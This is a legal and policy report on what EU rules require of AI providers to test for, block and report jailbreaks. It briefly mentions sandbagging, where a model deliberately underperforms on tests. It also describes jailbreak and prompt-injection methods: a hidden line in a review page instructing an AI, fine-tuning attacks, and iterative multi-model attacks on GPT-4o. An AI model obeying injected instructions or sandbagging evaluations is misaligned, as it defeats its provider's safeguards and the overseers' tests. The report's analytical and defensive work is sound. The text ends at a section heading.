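# Provider duties to detect and mitigate jailbreak misuse of general-purpose AI models

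## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the companies responsible for them

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do what its developer built safeguards to prevent, without changing the model. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, separate programs that screen requests and answers, limits on who gets access, monitoring, and account bans. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York, China and South Korea have placed duties on companies that develop AI models, and some of those duties affect what a company must do to find jailbreaks before releasing a model, stop them while the model is in use, and report and repair the damage afterwards.

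Suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks for the murderer's name, and the chatbot refuses. The reader then asks for a comic sketch in which two librarians quarrel over the last chapter, and the chatbot writes one in which a librarian blurts out the name. The reader has jailbroken the chatbot without breaking into any system or changing the model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its behaviour).

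In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives two reasons why some wording gets past a model's refusals. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the rest of a model's training, so a model can understand an unusual request without having learned to refuse it. Developers also train models to follow instructions, which can conflict with training them to refuse some requests.

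### Prompt injection, fine-tuning attacks and theft

Prompt injection uses text to override the instructions a model is supposed to follow. This text is often in material the model reads while doing a task for a user. For example, someone who does not want spoilers might ask a chatbot to summarise a page of book reviews in which the page's author has hidden a line telling any AI assistant to name the murderer. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls a document rather than the conversation. The attack is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

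*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (getting past the model's own safety training) and an injection by its method (overriding trusted instructions). An attack can be both or only one. Talking a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules. A forbidden request to a model without an application's instructions can be a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is nothing to override. NIST's definition of a jailbreak is narrower in one respect, since it requires the attacker to be the system's main user. This makes it more useful for provider duties, because a company that wants to ban misusers has to know whether its customer wrote the hostile text or merely opened a page that contained it.

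A fine-tuning attack changes the model by training it further on examples of the answers it refuses to give, until it no longer refuses. The attacker can then ask directly, without a jailbreak prompt. This requires some control over the model's weights, which an attacker can get by downloading a model whose developer has published them, or by using a service that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model.

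Theft differs from jailbreaking because the thief wants the model itself. The thief may copy the weights from the developer's computers or send the model so many queries that its inner workings can be inferred, which NIST calls model extraction. NIST notes that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who knows the weights can mount stronger ones. But a provider could secure its weights perfectly and still have a chatbot that users can jailbreak.

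### Misuse is not malfunction

If the chatbot names the murderer to a reader who asked only when the author was born, it has malfunctioned, because neither the developer nor the reader wanted that answer. In a jailbreak, the reader wants the answer and works to get it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models lists theft, misuse and the consequences of malfunction as separate things for a provider's protections to prevent.

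The distinction matters in law because misuse puts a second person's deliberate act between the company and the harm, so the company can be at fault only for what it should have foreseen or prevented. The EU's AI Act does not include jailbreaks among its 68 definitions, published online by the European Commission as *Article 3*, but it does partly cover this issue. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. It also defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes certain harms, such as a death, even if only indirectly. A jailbroken system may have run just as its engineers expected, apart from one safeguard that let a request through, so whether a harmful jailbreak qualifies depends largely on how broadly one reads the word "incident".

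### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ widely in what they unlock. The most developed vocabulary for describing these differences comes from a company document, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic published it after the US government had restricted two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. The vocabulary is based on the idea of a safety margin, which means that Anthropic sets its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers, to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

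Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must not reveal the endings of detective novels. A safety margin means that it also declines to discuss chapter one. A minor jailbreak gets the reader an answer about chapter one, which the developer would have allowed if it could have told the cases apart. A narrow harmful jailbreak reveals the ending of one particular novel, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that reveals the ending of every novel in the shop. For cyberattacks, which are Anthropic's concern, a minor jailbreak gets help with some routine security work, a narrow harmful one unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

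"Universal" describes how much the technique unlocks in a given model. NIST uses a separate term, "transferable," for an attack that also works on other companies' models.

Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. This is plausible as a general rule, but a single answer can be harmful enough by itself. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks accounts for this by allowing a single severe output to raise the grade, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. What counts as a jailbreak also depends partly on what a provider has decided to prevent. For example, Anthropic does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation, and publishes those prompts itself.

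### The path of a request

Many people use large models as a hosted service, in which the model runs on computers the provider controls and users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anthropic lists four kinds of safeguard around its hosted model Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. They act at different moments, as the request for the librarian sketch illustrates.

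1. The user writes the request and sends it. The user controls the wording, the language and the number of attempts. The provider controls who may have an account.
2. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, reads the request. The provider trains it and decides how suspicious it should be. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model. The librarian sketch might well get through, since on its face it asks for comedy.
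3. The model answers or refuses. The provider has shaped that choice in training. If another company built the product, its system prompt shapes the choice too.
4. An output classifier, also the provider's, reads the answer. It has a better chance with the sketch, because the murderer's name is there in the text however innocent the request looked.
5. The service stores the exchange in a log. The provider decides what to keep and for how long, within the limits that privacy law and its contracts set.
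6. The provider's staff and programs review the logs later. They look for patterns that no single exchange shows, such as one account that has ordered forty sketches about forty novels. The provider then decides whether to close the account, retrain a classifier or notify an authority.

Testing before release runs trial attacks through the first four steps. Blocking happens at the second, third and fourth steps. Detection depends mostly on the log and the review, and a provider can report only what someone has noticed.

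Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it required 30-day retention of customer data for that model to research and mitigate jailbreaks, and that this policy carried real costs with customers.

The third step is weaker than a model's refusals of blunt requests suggest. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, gave 39 text models 1,200 prompts, first plainly and then with jailbreak techniques. With the jailbreaks, 35 of the models received a lower safety grade, and safety scores fell by 19.81% on average. The size of that drop is uncertain, because the automated judge had a 17.1% rate of passing unsafe answers as safe and a 29.7% rate of marking safe answers as unsafe, and this draft version of the benchmark covered only English and single exchanges. Still, lower grades for so many models are good reason to measure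 ordinary refusals and resistance to attack separately.

In the simplest arrangement, the provider controls everything after the first step. It gives up some of that control when another company builds a product on the model. That company writes the system prompt, chooses which documents and tools the model can reach, and deals with the customer, whom the provider may never identify. A developer that publishes the weights gives up much more control, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without classifiers or logs and can train it to stop refusing.

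### Who owes the duties

The AI Act assigns duties by role, based on European Commission definitions in Article 3. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Its provider is whoever develops it or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether for money or for free. Providers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it.

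A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI system on such a model, whether the model is its own or another firm's. Anthropic, for example, is both the provider of its Claude models and a downstream provider, because it runs a chat service on them.

The Act's nearest term to "user" is "deployer", which covers people and organizations using an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot at home for amusement is therefore neither a provider nor a deployer, and the Act's duties fall on the companies that provide or deploy the chatbot.

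The distinction between model and system causes some trouble for jailbreak safeguards in particular. Rules for systems depend on the context of use, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains, while rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the model's eventual use. An input classifier is part of the service but not of the model's weights. The Commission's document, which dates from before the EU had a final Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models, described the division of measures between the model and system layers as an important open question.

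The strictest duties, in Article 55, apply only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons, which jailbreaks could contribute to, and loss of control over autonomous models, which can happen without a jailbreak.

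Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, which put it in this class, when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions, multiplications and similar steps on decimal numbers). That is a hundred times the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. In 2025 the Commission cited an estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros.

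A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may contest the presumption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as the number of users and the tools the model can access.

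In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Act's text as of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. Computation is a proxy for what a model can do and does not measure how easily somebody can jailbreak it, so a smaller model with hardly any safeguards can stay below the threshold.

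### Why the law cannot ask for complete resistance

Providers do not promise to stop every jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" against them. In its earlier statement on Fable 5, the company said that every safeguard used in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, because it was protesting a government order that had taken its newest models off the market, and a requirement for perfect safeguards would have weakened its case.

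Researchers without that interest have reached a similar view of prompt injection, a related problem. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement in the field that it can be contained but not solved, and name OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre among those who have publicly acknowledged this. Part of their reasoning also applies to jailbreaks. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^50, or 10^250, possible inputs of just 50 tokens, and human or automated testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Successful attacks follow a fairly small number of recurring strategies that testers can concentrate on, so the figure does not prove that resistance is impossible. But testers who find no successful attack cannot conclude that none exists.

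A provider could get closer to complete resistance to jailbreaks by widening the safety margin until the chatbot refused even to discuss detective novels. The chatbot would then also turn away users with innocent questions, including, in cybersecurity, people who repair the flaws that attackers exploit.

A workable law has to regulate a provider's effort before release, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and the provider's response when a safeguard fails. All of these are harder to judge than whether a jailbreak happened. A provider can spend thousands of hours testing against the wrong attacks, its estimate of the remaining risk is no more reliable than those tests, and it cannot respond quickly to a jailbreak that nobody has noticed.

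## Which provisions of the EU AI Act cover jailbreaks

No article of the AI Act imposes a duty that refers to jailbreaks by name. Lawyers have to work out a provider's duties from the articles on testing, risk, incidents and cybersecurity, read together with the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. This limit matters for jailbreaks because the Act's clearest references to getting around safeguards are in recitals.

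### The four duties in Article 55

Providers of models with systemic risk have four lettered duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces online.

Point (a) requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Adversarial testing means attacking one's own model, and jailbreaking is the obvious way to attack a chatbot, so point (a) obliges providers to look for jailbreaks and record what they find. Recital 114, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, adds that providers should evaluate a model in particular before it first goes on the market, and that either their own staff or independent outsiders can do the testing. The purpose of the testing is to find and reduce systemic risks, so point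 (a) does not oblige providers to test for jailbreaks that pose no such risk.

Point (b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. The duty to block jailbreaks comes mostly from the word "use", since a person who jailbreaks a model is using it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that points (a) and (b) clearly extend to misuse. Point (b) is also the best basis for a duty to monitor the model after release. Recital 114 gives such monitoring as an example of how providers should keep assessing and reducing risk, though Article 55 does not mention it.

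The scope of point (b) depends on which risks count as systemic. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, names four that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Gardhouse and colleagues treat all of these except loss of control as misuse risks. A jailbreak matters under point (b) if it helps someone cause one of these harms, or another on a similar scale. Providers' own rules usually forbid much more, so a jailbreak can violate a company's policy without raising any question under Article 55.

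Point (c) requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Harm triggers this duty, so providers do not normally have to report a jailbreak that causes none, although the definition of a serious incident is open to interpretation.

Point (d) requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Whether this includes resistance to jailbreaks is unclear.

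Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. The same is true of jailbreaks. Article 55 states the legal obligation in a few broad phrases, and the Code provides nearly all the detail about what a provider should do.

### What providers of less capable models owe

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models whether or not the models pose systemic risk. It covers documentation and copyright, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains, and leaves substantial risk management to Article 55. Article 53 does not require providers of models outside the systemic-risk class to test their models with attacks, block jailbreaks or monitor for misuse.

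Article 53 comes closest to a jailbreak duty when it requires providers to give companies that build on their models a good understanding of the models' capabilities and limitations. A known weakness to jailbreaks is arguably a limitation. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act leaves this duty vague, so a provider might offer only high-level caveats, and the downstream companies have few ways to demand more. The duty also doesn't require the provider to fix a weakness it discloses.

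The boundary between the two classes is less settled than the computing threshold suggests. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that a model belongs in the stricter class only if it also poses a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65), although Article 51 appears to require only high-impact capabilities. If the paper is right, a provider could accept that its model is among the most capable and still argue that it owes no adversarial testing. Gardhouse and colleagues also see considerable uncertainty about the definition of systemic risk, including whether a risk must meet all of its criteria at once.

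### Safety or cybersecurity

Recital 115 lists what providers should consider when they protect a model against malicious use and attacks. The list includes leaks, cyberattacks, theft and "circumvention of safety measures", which fairly describes a jailbreak. The recital treats all of these as cybersecurity, so under its wording, a provider whose chatbot is easy to jailbreak could be in breach of point (d).

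The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides the subject differently. Its Safety and Security chapter puts jailbreaks under Commitment 5, on safety, where Measure 5.1 calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Commitment 6, on security, covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Unlike Commitment 5, it cites recital 115 as part of its legal basis.

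The Code's arrangement fits the facts better, since securing a model's weights doesn't stop someone with a valid account from jailbreaking it. Gardhouse and colleagues also discuss point (d) as protection against theft and address misuse under points (a) and (b).

Whether jailbreaks fall under Commitment 5 or Commitment 6 matters mainly because Commitment 6 exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But if jailbreaks fell under Commitment 6 instead of Commitment 5, a signatory could drop its defences against them as soon as another company published the weights of a better model. Commitment 5 has no such exemption and lasts for the model's whole life, whereas Commitment 6 ends when the provider publishes the weights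 or securely deletes them.

The two commitments also have different standards for success. For security, a provider names the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out and chooses protections to match. For safety, its safeguards must reduce systemic risk to an acceptable level, judged by criteria the provider has written and justified beforehand.

The ambiguity remains for a company that has not signed the Code. Such a company has to satisfy Article 55 directly, and the Commission could use recital 115 to argue that weak jailbreak resistance breaches point (d) as well as point (b). This probably makes little difference to whether the company has a duty, since a provider covered by Article 55 owes all four duties, but it could affect which evidence the company needs to produce.

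The Code also partly resolves whether a duty about models can extend to a classifier outside the model. Samwald and colleagues state that the chapter concerns models, not systems, but that providers should take account of the surrounding system, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, because it affects how well safeguards work. Their examples of safety measures include filtering a model's inputs and outputs.

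### What signing the Code does

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that it is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Signatories that follow it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, but Samwald and colleagues write that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

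The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its Recital 41 describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Such a presumption would mean that regulators take adherence to the Code as showing compliance with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote when the Code appeared that it offered this presumption, and Gardhouse and colleagues make the same claim. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that CSET had expected to follow.

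Under Article 55(2), providers are presumed to comply only if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and only for the duties those standards cover. Until such a standard exists, a provider that has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can cite it as evidence that its jailbreak safeguards are good enough, but the Commission can still disagree.

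The European Commission lists 28 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so its commitments cover jailbreaks, but it must prove compliance with the transparency and copyright rules in another way. The list does not include Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much protection the Code provides, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

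If a provider of a systemic-risk model does not follow the Code, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 55 does not define "adequate". CSET expected the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour the Commission would want from companies that did not follow it. If CSET is right, a company that declined to sign would still have to produce test results and safeguards roughly comparable to those under Commitment 5, without knowing in advance which differences the Commission would accept.

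### The ban on systems that make sexual images without consent

The provision in the Act closest to a direct duty to resist jailbreaks took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers a narrow class of content. The Digital Omnibus extended Article 5, which lists banned practices, to systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and to systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the ninth prohibited practice.

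The new Article 5(1a), set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers apps built for this purpose, as well as products with other purposes if they meet two conditions. First, the forbidden output must be reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. Second, the system must lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct observed or reported misuse.

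The article refers only to misuse, but under recital 12 this includes circumventing the safeguards. The recital's examples of safeguards include cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and tools for detecting abuse. Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. "Sufficiently reduce" is less strict than the article's "reliably prevent". Companies can realistically meet only the less strict test, because no provider can stop every jailbreak, but a court would have to reconcile the two.

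If a prompt that defeats an image generator's refusals spreads on a public forum, the result becomes foreseeable and anyone can reproduce it without technical skill, so a provider that learns of it and does nothing risks breaking the ban. A one-off failure that nobody can repeat would probably not meet the test. Images from a model that someone had retrained not to refuse might not meet it either, because retraining may count as significant technical modification.

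This ban reaches many companies that Article 55 does not, because it applies to AI systems and has no computing threshold. A small firm with an image generator built on another company's model has to comply. The ban is otherwise much narrower than Article 55. It does not cover jailbreaks that help with weapons or cyberattacks. The part about adults covers images, video, audio and similar material, so a text-only chatbot appears to fall outside that part.

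The measures in Recital 12 also depend on how much control the provider has over the system. A company that runs its system through a website could trace and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. After a reported circumvention, the company's corrective measures have to be reasonable given how it released the system, including whether the release was open source.

The ban applies to deployers only when they use a system to make the forbidden material, including by getting around its safeguards. A private person at home is not a deployer, so any case against them would have to come from other law, such as national criminal law.

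Testing for child abuse material carries its own legal risk because a tester who succeeds may have produced illegal content. Recital 13 lists red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) among the activities the ban should not prevent. This protection depends on whether national law gives the tester a defence, so a company with testers in several countries has to check each country's law.

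### High-risk systems and Article 15(5)

The Act also sets security rules for high-risk systems. These are systems intended for certain sensitive uses, such as education or the administration of justice, and systems that are products the EU already regulates or that help keep such products safe. Article 15(5) requires them to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

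A jailbreak could be such an input, but the phrase "unauthorised third parties" seems to exclude jailbreaks by authorised users. For example, if an AI system ranks job applicants, an applicant who hides instructions in a CV to get a better ranking is plainly a third party, and this is prompt injection. But a recruiter who jailbreaks the system to make it rank people by age, which its provider has tried to prevent, is an authorised user.

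Gardhouse and colleagues read the duty more broadly, as covering both users and third parties who try to bypass safeguards. The text gives limited support for this reading, and recital 37 of the Omnibus also describes the high-risk rules as addressing attacks by third parties. Article 9 covers some misuse by users, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to assess risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, whoever is responsible for it.

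*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15(5) into questions for companies, including what measures they have for detecting incidents and responding to breaches, and whether they reassess the risks after an update or retraining. A company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model should also ask what the supplier discloses about the model's vulnerabilities and what protection the contract provides. These are sensible questions because such a company cannot fix the model's refusals itself.

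General-purpose chatbots may also be high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses consistently across its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this approach, the provider of an ordinary chatbot could owe duties under Article 15(5) even if it never intended the product for schools or courts.

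The Omnibus also lets some high-risk systems meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. Recital 19 limits this to requirements covered by the product's declaration of conformity under that law.

None of the duties in Article 15 apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and a year later for the products covered by Annex I. The Omnibus, which entered into force six days before the first date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Any paper from 2026 that presents Article 15(5) as already binding relies on the old date.

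### When each duty applies

| Provision | Who owes the duty | Start date | Products already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 for models released before the start date |
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 for models released before the start date |
| Article 5, sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Providers of any AI system, and deployers who use one for this purpose | 2 December 2026 | No later date |
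| Article 15(5), uses in Annex III | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
| Article 15(5), products in Annex I | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant design change |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception to the last column. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

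Article 111(3) sets the later date for older general-purpose models, and the Omnibus left it unchanged when it amended the surrounding paragraphs. In July 2025 CSET named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in the systemic-risk class. All four were on the market before the start date, so their providers have until August 2027 to make any they still offer comply with Article 55. A model released in 2026, such as Fable 5, gets no extra time. The delay depends on each model's release date, so a provider can owe Article 55 duties for its newest model while an older and perhaps more easily jailbroken one remains exempt for another eight months.

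## Testing a model against jailbreaks before release

Article 55(1)(a) requires adversarial testing that follows "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not specify how hard providers must attack their models, who should do it or what result is good enough. Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter give signatories fairly detailed rules on effort and personnel, but each provider still writes its own criteria for an acceptable result.

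### What the Code requires

Measure 3.2 requires signatories to use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Samwald and colleagues list red-teaming among the possible methods, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Appendix 3 sets the standard for the full assessment that a signatory completes before putting a model on the market, but lighter checks during development do not have to meet it.

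A provider has to test what its model could do for a criminal without safeguards, and how hard the safeguards are to bypass. For the bookshop's chatbot, this means first checking whether it can give the novels' endings with its safeguards off, since it needs no safeguards if it can't. The provider then tests whether a reader can get the endings out of it with the safeguards on.

Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which is technical work to bring out a model's full abilities, because an unskilled tester will underestimate them. Testers can give the model more computing time, better prompts, tools or further training. They must at least match the skill of the attackers the provider is worried about, and give the model at least the tools it is likely to have in real products. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.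 The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers report doing. The reported methods include "pass@5" scoring, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

Appendix 3.3 covers the safeguards and explicitly mentions jailbreaking. The more a provider relies on a safeguard to keep risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard under attack. A provider can therefore comply with little jailbreak testing if its model lacks dangerous abilities, but it must test a classifier extensively against attacks if it relies on that classifier to make a capable model safe.

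Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires testers who understand both model evaluation and the risk in question. A doctorate or three years of relevant work would indicate this. Testers need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They also need engineering support to spot refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods.

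Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified outsiders to test the model. They count as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. Government testers, such as those who attacked Fable 5's safeguards in 2026, seem to qualify. A signatory can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. After a failed search, it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

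Providers can still influence outside testers who are formally independent. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes non-disclosure agreements that prevent testers from publicly disclosing weaknesses, and companies that listen to testers but dispute how severe their findings are. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release for many developers, so this account is first-hand but comes from one side of the dispute.

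### The Model Report

Signatories report their results in a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report, including the detailed jailbreak results, can arrive up to 15 business days (about three weeks) later. In that case, the signatory must first submit an interim report that explains the reasons for release.

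In the report, the provider must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The justification must include a safety margin, meaning an allowance for error in the risk assessment, including the possibility that someone bypasses the safeguards. The term has a different meaning when applied to classifiers.

Measure 7.3 requires the provider to compare the systemic risks with its safeguards in place against the risks from the fully elicited model. This is probably the most informative part for jailbreaks. The difference is the protection the provider believes its safeguards supply, and roughly what a complete jailbreak would remove. If the difference is large, the case for release depends on the safeguards, so the AI Office has reason to look closely at how the provider tested them.

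The report must also describe each safeguard and its limitations, how testers elicited and scored the model's responses, and what access and resources they had. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples let an official see what the scorer counted as a success, but are far too few to estimate how often the scorer was wrong. The provider must also include outside evaluators' reports, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A confidentiality agreement might therefore keep an evaluator's report from the AI Office, but the provider must still supply all results relevant to the risk.

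A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds, and usually every six months for its most capable models. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change.

### How a test produces a number

Testers start by listing tasks that the model should refuse. They choose types of attack and set a budget in attempts, money or hours of expert time. People or programs then carry out the attacks, and a judge, often another AI model, decides which answers contain the forbidden material. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

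The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. An attempt can be a single message, or a long search in which an attacking program rewrites its request after every refusal. Two models with a 5% rate may therefore differ greatly in how well they resist attack.

A low rate also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

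1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a p = 0.1% chance of success and an attacker makes n = 1,000 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. About 3,000 attempts would raise that to 95%. If a provider cuts p to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which may take little effort if a program makes them.

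Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. It can understate it because attackers learn from earlier attempts. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), a group of small models attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o over 15 rounds, sharing and recombining the attacks that worked. An AI judge scored 33.3% of attacks as successful in the first two rounds and 73.3% in the last.

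The formula can also overstate the danger. If a model always answers one of 1,000 forbidden requests and never answers the other 999, the average attack success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who wants one of those 999 answers will not get it by asking 1,000 times. Providers can also close an account after a run of suspicious failures, which limits n. Separate rates for each task that show how success grows with the number of attempts are therefore much more useful than an average rate.

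### When the judge is wrong

The experiment by Riegler and colleagues also shows how much the judge matters. In January 2026 they ran 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The attackers, five copies of a model small enough to run on consumer hardware, sought instructions for explosives, a phishing email and help breaking into a computer. Each target model judged the other's answers.

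GPT-4o, acting as the judge, scored 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful. One of the researchers read all 90 of those answers and found no usable harmful content. Some reinterpreted the request harmlessly or gave general information with caveats. Others were refusals in a structured format, which the judge had misclassified as compliance. For attacks on GPT-4o itself, the judge counted 137 successes (60.9%), and the researcher confirmed 103 (45.8% of all attacks). Riegler and colleagues point out that a buyer who used the judge's scores to reject any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed the difference between them.

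The finding that Claude gave no harmful answers is less certain than the difference between the models. One researcher read only the answers that the judge had counted as successes, so the figures leave out any harmful answers the judge missed. The researcher also read each answer only once and did not log the decisions, so nobody can check how consistently the researcher applied the standard. Three automated graders using a published scoring scheme each rated a much higher share of answers as harmful for GPT-4o (13.6% to 44.0%) than for Claude (1.9% to 11.6%).

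Newer models had superseded both by mid-2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The problem with judges is more likely to persist. The judge in MLCommons' benchmark made the same kind of mistake.

### Three Claude models and 7,826 harmful requests

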